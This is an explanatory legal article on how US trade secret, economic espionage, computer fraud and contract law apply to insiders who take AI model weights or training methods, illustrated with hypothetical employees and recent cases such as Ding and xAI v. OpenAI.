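# US law against employees who take AI models: trade secrets, computer fraud and economic espionage

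## What an insider can take from an AI developer, and which laws forbid it

Companies that build advanced AI models keep much of their work secret, but some employees, contractors and executives have access to the models or methods through their jobs. These insiders can copy files, remember methods, or misuse systems they already have access to. Four bodies of US law are relevant. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) lets a company sue over a stolen trade secret, and the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) makes the theft a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids unauthorized access to computers, and contract law covers the promises employees make in their employment agreements. Congress did not write any of these statutes with AI in mind, and how well they fit depends a good deal on what the insider takes.

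### Weights, techniques, code and chips

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. *The Great American AI Act*, a 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, treats the weights as the model itself, a set of values defining a mathematical function that turns inputs into predictions.

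To run a model, a computer converts the user's input into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until it reaches an output. This arithmetic works the same way no matter who owns the computer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its V3 model so that anyone could lawfully download and run it. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. Whoever holds such a file still needs a fair number of AI chips and some software to load it, but renting chips to run a model costs far less than training one. A thief avoids paying for the data, research and computing power that produced the weights. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer can lose control of a model while still having all its files.

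A technique is knowledge of how to build or train a model, such as an architecture, a recipe for preparing data, or a list of failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts techniques by whether developers use them before and during the main training run, after it, or when the finished model is running. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers people prefer. A rival that obtained this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have used the method to improve every language model it trained from then on.

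Techniques can be very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. But a training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Other AI developers are therefore the buyers best placed to exploit one, and they are also the companies most likely to hire a departing researcher.

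Weights are also easier to confine than techniques. A developer can keep weights on guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but a technique is usually spread across code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable techniques can also be described briefly. Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 report thought that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This was the judgment of 20 specialists about what could happen, and it does not rest on a count of actual leaks. Stolen weights can also expose techniques, since someone who studies them can sometimes work out part of how the developer made them.

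An insider can also take source code or chip designs. Source code consists of the programs that people write to train and run models. A thief who has the code but not the weights must still pay for the training. Using a stolen chip design requires a manufacturer. The best-known prosecution over AI secrets involves this kind of material. The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google described its AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

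Exfiltration means moving protected information out of the developer's control without permission. An insider can do this by recording conversations as well as by uploading files or copying them to a USB stick. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly planting a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device plugged into the back of a television, hidden in toilet paper, about two days after someone had put it there. Meetings in that room often dealt with unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, as Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording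 device*. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, an offense under wiretapping law, which is outside the four bodies of law described here. The allegation is unproven, and a judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

### Who can act, and what they must prove

The same act can lead to both a civil case and a criminal one. In a civil case, the company that owns the secret sues. It has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and it can win money or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes. It has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the sentence can include prison.

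Federal law applies across the country, and each state has its own laws as well. Contract law is mostly state law, so a promise that binds an employee in one state can be unenforceable in another. States also have their own trade secret laws, which the federal statutes expressly leave in force.

A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using another's trade secret in a way the civil law forbids. The DTSA claim and the two EEA crimes are all in chapter 90 of Title 18 of the US Code, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full.

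| Law | Who can act | What they must prove | Maximum penalty | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1836) | The owner of the secret, in federal court | The defendant misappropriated a trade secret connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No prison. Damages for the owner's loss and the defendant's gain, or a royalty; for willful and malicious conduct, up to twice that sum on top, plus legal fees | 2016 |
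| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 (theft of trade secrets) | Federal prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received such a trade secret, meant to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | For a person, 10 years and a fine. For an organization, a fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | 1996 |
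| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 (economic espionage) | Federal prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | For a person, 15 years and a $5 million fine. For an organization, a fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | 1996 |
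| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), offense of obtaining information | Federal prosecutors; in some cases a victim who suffers damage or loss can also sue | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the authorization given, and so obtained information | 1 year for a basic first offense; 5 years if, for example, the motive was private financial gain or the information was worth over $5,000; 10 years for a repeat offender | 1986 |
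| Employment agreements, under state contract law | The employer | A valid contract, a breach by the employee and, to recover compensation, resulting harm | No prison. Compensation, and sometimes an injunction | No single statute |

In the third row, a foreign instrumentality is a company or other body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A violation of section 1831 is in some ways easier to prove than the offense in the row above, because prosecutors need not show that anyone meant to profit or that the owner stood to be hurt. But they must connect the theft with a foreign state, which can be the hardest part of the case.

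Unlike trade secret law, the CFAA covers improper access to a computer, even if the information taken isn't secret. It is hard to apply to insiders because they usually have permission to use the system. An employer may have the least to prove under an employment agreement, which can cover confidential information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. However, breaching an agreement also carries the mildest consequences.

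Prosecutors can often charge a person accused of stealing trade secrets under the CFAA or the federal wire fraud statute as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. The prison terms in the table are maximums for each count, and actual sentences can be far lower. Anthony Levandowski, who took files on self-driving cars as he prepared to leave Google, received 18 months under section 1832, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

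### Why the crime came in 1996 and the lawsuit in 2016

Before 1996, no general federal law made it a crime to steal a private company's trade secrets. Prosecutors relied on fraud statutes and on the National Stolen Property Act of 1934, which covers stolen "goods, wares, merchandise" that cross state lines. In *United States v. Brown* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the 1934 act did not cover a computer program's source code, because the code was intangible. Around the same time, with the Cold War over, US officials warned Congress that foreign governments were turning their intelligence services toward American companies. Congress addressed both problems in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Section 1831 covers theft for foreign states, and section 1832 covers theft for anybody else's commercial benefit.

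The 1996 act, however, did not let the owner of a stolen secret sue. Congress added that right only in 2016, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* show. Until then the chapter allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction, but a company that wanted damages generally had to rely on state law. Nearly every state had adopted some version of a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, but the versions differed. A company pursuing a former employee across state lines could have to ask a second state's courts for help, and the files could move again in the meantime. Federal prosecutors had time to bring only a small share of possible cases. Businesses wanted a single national claim and quick access to a federal judge. The DTSA gave them both, and it passed 87 to 0 in the Senate and 410 to 2 in the House.

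Some newer proposals mention AI explicitly. The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill, concerns foreign actors who extract the capabilities of US models from outside, so the older laws would still cover a developer's own staff.

### Four invented insiders

Four imaginary people will serve to test these laws. Each has a job that gives legitimate access to a developer's secrets.

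Engineer A copies the weights of the developer's newest model to a personal cloud account, then leaves to join a rival. This is the closest of the four to ordinary theft because there is a copied file, the developer's logs may show where it went, and the new job suggests a motive.

Researcher B also leaves for another developer, but takes no file. B remembers an unpublished training method well enough to explain it at a whiteboard. No log records what a person remembers, and B can hardly do the new job without drawing on anything learned in the old one. A court would have to distinguish B's general skill, which B may use in the new job, from the former employer's secrets, which B may not use.

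Engineer C passes weights to a company backed by a foreign state. C may have made exactly the same copy as A, but the two cases differ in who receives it and in what C knew or intended. Ding's case suggests how much those differences can matter. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that in August 2026 a judge acquitted him of economic espionage but let his convictions for trade secret theft stand.

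Executive D has permission to use an unreleased model and runs it on the company's own servers for private ends, such as choosing personal investments. The weights never leave those servers, so there is no exfiltration, but if the model is capable enough, D may still gain more than A does. Laws against taking secrets and breaking into computers do not obviously cover D, who has done neither.

Whether the prospect of punishment deters these four matters as much as which of them the law covers, because courts mostly act after the event. A judge can send Engineer A to prison and order the file destroyed, but the developer will not get its secret back if A has already passed copies to people whom no US court can reach.

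## When model weights and training methods count as trade secrets

Whether Engineer A or Researcher B took a trade secret depends on a single definition, which applies to the civil claim and to both federal crimes. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets three conditions:

- The information is financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information.
- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
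- It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Owners do not register trade secrets, so a court usually decides whether something was a trade secret only after somebody has allegedly taken it. Protection has no fixed term and lasts as long as the information meets all three conditions.

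### The kind of information

Nearly anything an AI developer knows is the kind of information that can be a trade secret. The statute lists methods, techniques, programs and codes as examples, and it covers intangible information as well as files and papers. The definition easily covers a weights file and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the model or how far each step may adjust the weights. It also covers a data mixture, meaning the proportions of web pages, books, code and other text in the training data, and a method that exists only in researchers' heads.

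A record of failed experiments, which lawyers call negative know-how, counts too. The DTSA's definition closely follows the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whose drafters commented that long and expensive research proving that a process will not work could be of great value to a competitor. If a developer spent months of computing time on methods that failed, its record of them could save a rival most of that time.

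The law professor Camilla Hrdy points out in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that trade secret law, unlike patent and copyright law, does not require a human creator. A training recipe that an AI system devised can therefore be a trade secret.

### Reasonable measures

The measures only have to be reasonable, so a successful theft does not by itself show that the owner was careless. Courts look at passwords, limits on who can open a file, monitoring and confidentiality agreements.

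Many people end up with access to a large language model's weights because many teams work on the model, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper describes limiting access to people who need it, for only as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. A developer that takes these precautions has a good case that its weights are trade secrets. Wide access within a company does not necessarily defeat such a claim. Linwei Ding's lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets, but the jury convicted him.

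Training techniques need the same care as weights, though they are harder to confine. If a developer keeps its weights on a guarded server but leaves its training recipe on a page open to every contractor, it may have a trade secret only in the weights.

A trade secret claim is weaker still if the owner has disclosed the secret to an outsider who owes no duty of confidence. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a federal court dismissed a woman's DTSA claims because she had voluntarily disclosed her supposedly proprietary frameworks to OpenAI while using ChatGPT to create them, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026). A company could lose protection the same way if its engineers paste unpublished methods into a consumer chatbot. The risk depends partly on the contract, since OpenAI's business licenses included mutual confidentiality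 terms in 2025 and its ordinary terms of use did not, according to Hrdy's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025).

### Value that comes from secrecy

Weights meet the value condition most clearly. A competitor that obtained them could serve the model at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original developer's advantage, according to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory.

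Hyperparameters are harder to protect as trade secrets because developers that release models openly often publish these settings, and a value close to a published one is unlikely to qualify as a secret. But courts have long accepted that a combination can be a secret even if all its parts are public. A developer's best argument is usually that the whole set of values, which its engineers tuned together over many trial runs, is a secret. The same goes for a data mixture, whose sources may all be on the open web even though the proportions took months of experiments to find.

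Before 2016, information could be a trade secret under the federal definition only if it was not generally known to "the public." Congress replaced "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. For a training method, that mostly means other AI developers. A method that all the leading developers already use is probably not a trade secret, even if none of them has published it and nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

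If two developers find the same method separately, both can hold it as a trade secret. Each can sue someone who steals it, but neither can sue the other, because the statute allows independent derivation. As more developers find the method, it comes closer to being generally known, though the statute sets no number at which that happens.

Millions of people can use a model through a website or programming interface without receiving its weights, because the model runs on the developer's servers and only its answers are sent back. Google's search algorithm is also hidden from its users, and the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* lists it among the best-known trade secrets, along with the formula for Coca-Cola. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) sorts product features by how hard they are to discover. Trade secret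 law does not protect what anyone can see by using or opening the product. It protects what takes real effort to work out, but only against theft and breach of confidence. Code that runs only on the vendor's servers gets full protection in practice, because outsiders can study its behavior but cannot reach the code itself, and weights behind an interface are in much the same position.

Outsiders can sometimes work out a small part of a model's weights by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen queries to two small OpenAI models and, for under $20, calculated the final layer of weights. They also learned each model's width, a hyperparameter, but did not recover the rest of the weights.

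AI may also reduce how much information is hard enough to discover to qualify as a trade secret. Coding agents now reverse engineer programs so easily that, as Mandel and colleagues argue, the law's logic would leave the software in downloadable apps with no trade secret protection. A developer that installs model weights on customers' phones would run a similar risk. Courts may have to decide whether a training method is "readily ascertainable" if an AI research agent could rediscover it in a week.

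### What ends protection

A developer loses trade secret protection when it publishes a paper, releases weights for download or lets a patent application become public. A leak can also end protection. Mondaq's *ChatGPT Business Use May Cause Loss of Trade Secret Protections* quotes a federal appeals court's statement in *Defiance Button* (1985) that information stops being a trade secret once it is disclosed, even by accident.

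A leak does not always destroy a trade secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court accepted that a secret might survive an obscure or short-lived posting on the internet. The DVD encryption secrets in that case had spread too widely for a preliminary injunction to help. A developer might keep its trade secret if it gets a leaked weights file taken down within an hour, but probably not if thousands of people have already copied the file. The leaker is still liable, but the developer has little claim against people who download the file after it has spread widely.

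Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to work out how it operates. All state trade secret laws permit it, according to the American Bar Association's handbook on the Economic Espionage Act (*C. Reverse Engineering*, 2017), and so does the federal definition. A rival that learns a secret this way may use it freely. The owner keeps its rights against anyone who steals the secret, unless the rival publishes it or the reverse engineering shows that anyone could easily do the same.

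### Is distillation reverse engineering?

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to one model, collects the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

In early 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the lawyer Sarah Tishler's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Beck Reed Riden). American companies distill each other's models too. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that the practice was spreading among Chinese developers by November 2026.

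The federal definition of improper means includes misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but excludes reverse engineering. A company that distills a competitor's model, training its own model on the competitor's outputs, can argue that it did what a carmaker does when it buys a competitor's car and takes it apart. It can say that it paid for access, studied how the product behaved and built its own. It can add that it received only answers that the developer gives to any customer, and that its model's weights differ from those of the developer's model.

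Developers can respond by citing *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2020 that collecting them on a scale no human could manage might be improper. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants' collection was improper. The court compared the bot to the aerial photography in *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant to record its layout. The court in that earlier case held the method improper even though the photographers had not broken in.

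*Compulife* is an imperfect analogy for distillation, however. The quotes in that case came from a secret database, so someone who gathered enough of them had copied much of the database. A distiller gets a model that behaves like the original, but not the original's weights or training methods. To win, the developer has to persuade a court that the secret is the model's capability, even though customers pay to see that capability at work. Tishler describes one such theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned and the owner has chosen to offer it only through a controlled interface.

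OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use both forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, doubts that a mass-market contract nobody negotiated puts users under a duty of confidentiality, but notes that some courts have treated a knowing breach of such terms as improper means. That lawsuit, filed in February 2025, could have tested this. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused a competitor of using someone else's medical ID to get in and then using deceptive prompts to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. The case ended without a ruling on these questions after another company bought the defendant, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

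Tishler knew of no published decision on distillation itself. Under current law, a distiller that lies to open thousands of accounts has probably used improper means, because the statute lists misrepresentation as one. A distiller that pays for access under its own name has a much better defense to a trade secret claim, though it may still be liable for breach of contract. In either case, the developer must show that the model's answers contained a trade secret. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing law is probably too weak to stop large, state-backed campaigns. It supports the House bill on model theft but thinks the bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies so heavily on breaches of terms of service. Congress had still not passed the bill in mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI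 Race*.

An insider can make distillation more effective. Tishler imagines an engineer who knows which prompts best draw out a model's distinctive abilities and takes that knowledge to a competitor. The list of prompts could be a trade secret even if every query the competitor sends is lawful.

### Why developers rely less on copyright and patents

Copyright covers source code, but it may not cover weights. US copyright law protects original works by human authors, and weights are calculated by an optimization program. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the design of the model, much as a photographer chooses a scene and lets the camera record it. But many of those choices are choices of method, which copyright does not protect.

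The US Copyright Office has said that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is also a fixed copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) objects that the Office cited no case for this. This dispute is about whether a model infringes the copyright in books and images used to train it. A model could contain copies of other people's novels without its developer owning any copyright in the weights.

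If weights qualify for copyright, a developer could sue Engineer A for copying them without having to prove they were secret. Copyright would not help against Researcher B, who took only a method and copied no text or code. It also does little against distillation, which does not copy a model's code, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

A patent can protect a method even against a rival that invents it independently. But the inventor has to disclose the method, often within 18 months of applying, and the patent expires after about 20 years. Hrdy adds that examiners may reject an algorithm as an abstract idea, and that it is difficult to catch a competitor using a patented training method inside its own data center. For most training methods, secrecy is cheaper and easier. Lawyers told Law360 (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*) that companies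 now sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets partly because AI has little other protection.

### How precisely the developer must identify its secret

Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no document setting out what its owner claims, so an owner that sues has to describe the secret. "Our training methods" is too vague. A usable description might give the order in which the developer filtered its data, the thresholds it used at each step and when in training it changed the data mixture.

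Who wins can depend on when the owner has to identify the trade secret. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, a developer with a vague claim could search a rival's files and then describe its secret to match whatever it found. To prevent this, section 2019.210 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires the plaintiff to identify the trade secret with "reasonable particularity" before discovery about it begins.

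The DTSA has no such rule. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, confirmed this in August 2025 in a dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies, Quintara and Ruifeng. Quintara had sued under the DTSA alone, but the trial judge borrowed the California rule and ordered it to set out each secret in numbered form, like the claims of a patent. He then struck out nine of its eleven alleged secrets as too vague. Quintara dropped another and lost before a jury on the last one.

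In *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed the order that struck out the nine trade secrets. A DTSA plaintiff must still describe a secret with "sufficient particularity", enough to separate it from what people skilled in the trade already know. But whether the description meets that standard is a question of fact, which courts should usually settle at trial or at summary judgment, where a judge decides a case because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. The parties can refine the description during discovery. The court recognized that an owner has good reason to be vague at first, since a precise claim can show a rival where the real secrets are.

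A developer that sues a former employee in California can therefore obtain the employee's files sooner if it sues only under federal law. Many plaintiffs add a state claim, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide in *Quintara* whether the California rule binds federal courts that hear one. According to White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California*, the decision might prompt plaintiffs to challenge the rule in those cases too. Trial judges also keep wide powers over the order in which the parties exchange evidence, so the decision does not guarantee early access to a competitor's documents.

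### General skill, and the case of Researcher B

Courts across the country let people who change jobs use their general skill, knowledge and experience, including what they gained at their old job. In *AMP v. Fleischhacker* (1987), a maker of electrical connectors sued over a manager who had left for a competitor. The federal appeals court refused to treat the expertise he had built up over his career as his old employer's property.

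Information that an employee has memorized can still be a trade secret. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), former employees had used confidential client information partly from memory, and Washington's supreme court held that memorized information gets the same protection as a written list. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, similarly provides that memorized facts can be trade secrets if they meet the ordinary definition, and contrasts such facts with the employee's personal skills.

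The hard cases involve know-how that outsiders lack but that has become part of how a researcher works. One view is that general skill covers only what competent people across the trade already know, so the employer would own nearly everything else that meets the definition of a trade secret. Hrdy argued instead in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019) that some knowledge should stay with the employee even though it is secret and valuable. Her view protects workers better, but it leaves judges without a clear test. The federal definition does not mention general skill.

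Researcher B probably loses on either view if B explains the unpublished method to the new employer. The method is specific, the old employer paid to develop it, and B learned it under a duty to keep it secret, which a confidentiality clause would normally spell out. Disclosing it without consent is misappropriation, even though B took no file. B may still use published techniques, the ability to recognize when a training run is going wrong, and the judgment gained from running hundreds of experiments.

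Knowledge of failed experiments falls between trade secrets and general experience. An employee who recites the old employer's list of dead ends to a new employer discloses it. If the employee merely stays quiet when a colleague proposes something promising, or steers the team away from an approach that the employee knows will fail, a court might treat that as use of the secret or as experience. The old employer would struggle to prove use in any case.

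B may also have a defense if the new employer found the method independently, if someone published it before B spoke, or if the old employer left it where anyone on the staff could read it. If B never discloses or uses the method, taking the job is not misappropriation.

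## Suing the employee and the new employer under the Defend Trade Secrets Act

A developer with a valid trade secret must still show that someone misappropriated it. Under the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, a person can do this by acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. The developer usually also has to prove that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing. Because "reason to know" is enough, a company can't protect itself by failing to ask obvious questions.

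### Acquisition, disclosure and use

A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it if they know or have reason to know that it was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. A person can be liable for acquisition alone, without disclosing or using the secret.

A person misappropriates a secret by disclosing or using it without the owner's consent if they got it by improper means or under a duty to keep it secret. The same is true if they got it from someone else and had reason to know that this source had stolen it or owed the owner a duty of secrecy. The act also covers secrets acquired by accident. If a developer emails a training recipe to the wrong company, that company may not use the recipe once it has reason to know that it received a secret by mistake,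 unless it has already changed its position significantly, for example by building a product on the recipe.

Engineer A, who copied model weights to a personal cloud account before joining a rival, is probably liable already. A was allowed to work with the weights on the developer's systems but not to keep a copy. By making one, A knowingly breached a duty of secrecy, which the Act treats as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A's lawyer could reply that A obtained the weights lawfully on the job and has not touched the file since. That defense fails once A runs the model at the new job or gives a colleague the account password, because A has then used or disclosed the secret.

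### When the new employer is liable

Hiring A does not make the rival liable. If A keeps the file at home and never opens it, the rival has not acquired or used it.

The rival's position is much worse if one of its recruiters asks A to bring the weights and A does, because the rival has then acquired them by inducing a breach of duty. The rival may also be liable if nobody asked for the weights but a manager sees A load several hundred gigabytes of unexplained weights onto its servers, since that manager has reason to know where they came from.

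The employee might also secretly use the stolen model, for instance to generate training data for the rival's own model. Even if the rival's managers don't know, the rival may have to pay under *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.

A developer that discovers the copying will often write to the new employer at once. If the new employer uses the weights after receiving the letter, it does so with reason to know that they were taken improperly, which changes its legal position. Developers have good reason to sue the new employer as well as the employee, since the company usually has the product and the money. Waymo, for example, sued Uber over the files that Levandowski took.

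### Court orders and the right to take a job

When a former employee has a developer's weights in a cloud account, stopping the weights from spreading is more urgent for the developer than compensation. Under the DTSA, a judge can grant an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation and order the defendant to take active steps, such as deleting files or letting an expert search a laptop.

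An injunction under the Act may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". A judge can put conditions on a new job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, and what the person knows is not enough by itself. The injunction also may not conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work in their profession.

These limits respond to the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which some state courts accept. It lets an employer stop a former employee from taking a similar job elsewhere if the employee could not do that job without using the old employer's secrets. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for several months. The court doubted that he could plan the sales of Quaker's drinks while ignoring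 what he knew of PepsiCo's plans.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) explains that in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete, which California does not allow. Many leading AI developers are based in California and cannot use the doctrine there. Researcher B, who took no file, can start work at a California competitor the day after resigning.

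Elsewhere, employers can still rely on the doctrine in claims under state law. Some federal judges have also used its reasoning to decide whether a DTSA claim should go forward. In *Molon Motor v. Nidec* (2017), a manager had allegedly copied files to a portable drive before joining a competitor in a similar role. A federal judge in Illinois let the case against the competitor continue because those allegations supported an inference that the competitor would obtain the secrets.

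If an employee has taken files, a judge can temporarily bar them from a new job, even in California. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had uploaded its entire code base, including the code behind its chatbot Grok, to a personal cloud account. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded at a hearing on 2 September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, a short injunction that applies until the court can consider the matter fully. The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted all its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its offer.

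The order was temporary and based on alleged copying, so it is easier to reconcile with the DTSA than a ban based on what Li knew. But Li lost the job. A new employer might not wait for a recruit to clear his name, so a conditional order can have much the same effect as a ban that the act forbids.

Li also faced an FBI investigation. According to Tishler, quoted by her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, anything he told xAI's lawyers could help prosecutors, but xAI could ask the civil court to hold his silence against him. Li has denied wrongdoing. xAI's suit against him was still active in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

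The DTSA has a more drastic remedy for an employee who seems likely to ignore an order or destroy the evidence. A judge can send federal officers to seize property without warning the person who holds it. The developer must show, among other things, that:

- an ordinary injunction would fail because the person would evade it;
- it faces immediate and irreparable injury;
- it is likely to prove that the person misappropriated a trade secret by improper means, or conspired to;
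- the person actually has the secret and the property that officers would seize.

The court keeps whatever the officers take and holds a hearing within seven days. The developer must post security in advance and pay damages if the seizure was wrongful. Congress reserved these orders for "extraordinary circumstances". Seizure could work well against a departing engineer with weights on a portable drive and a flight booked for that evening. It would be less effective against Engineer A's cloud account, because A could have copied the file to other accounts the developer doesn't know about.

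### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI went on to sue OpenAI itself. Its complaint, filed on 24 September 2025 according to OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), described eight engineers and executives who had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly taken source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. xAI also alleged that several of the eight had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It argued that OpenAI had organized the departures to get its secrets, or had at least benefited from the theft.

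OpenAI asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they make a violation plausible. Lin ruled on 24 February 2026 that xAI's allegations did not. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that xAI had identified no misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight people who moved there at about the same time. Tishler notes that xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the secrets, built them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them over.

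xAI's success against Li had also hurt its case against OpenAI. Because the restraining order kept Li from ever starting work, xAI could not argue that he had used its code there as an OpenAI employee.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate first, and OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin denied the request on 9 March. She wrote that xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

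xAI's new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. Li understood both, and xAI had just released Grok 4. In xAI's view, OpenAI had invited him to present his work in order to learn how xAI had done it.

Lin dismissed the case for the last time on 15 June 2026, with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file the same claims again. She said that continuing would be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

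To show that OpenAI had induced a theft, xAI needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged Li to break his duty of secrecy. Asking a candidate to describe past work does not suggest this, because he can answer honestly without revealing a secret. An engineer can explain the kind of problem he worked on, his part in it and what he found hard, while leaving out the learning rates and the data mixture. Interviewers ask such questions to judge a candidate's ability and where he would fit. Lin wrote that if the question counted as inducement, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

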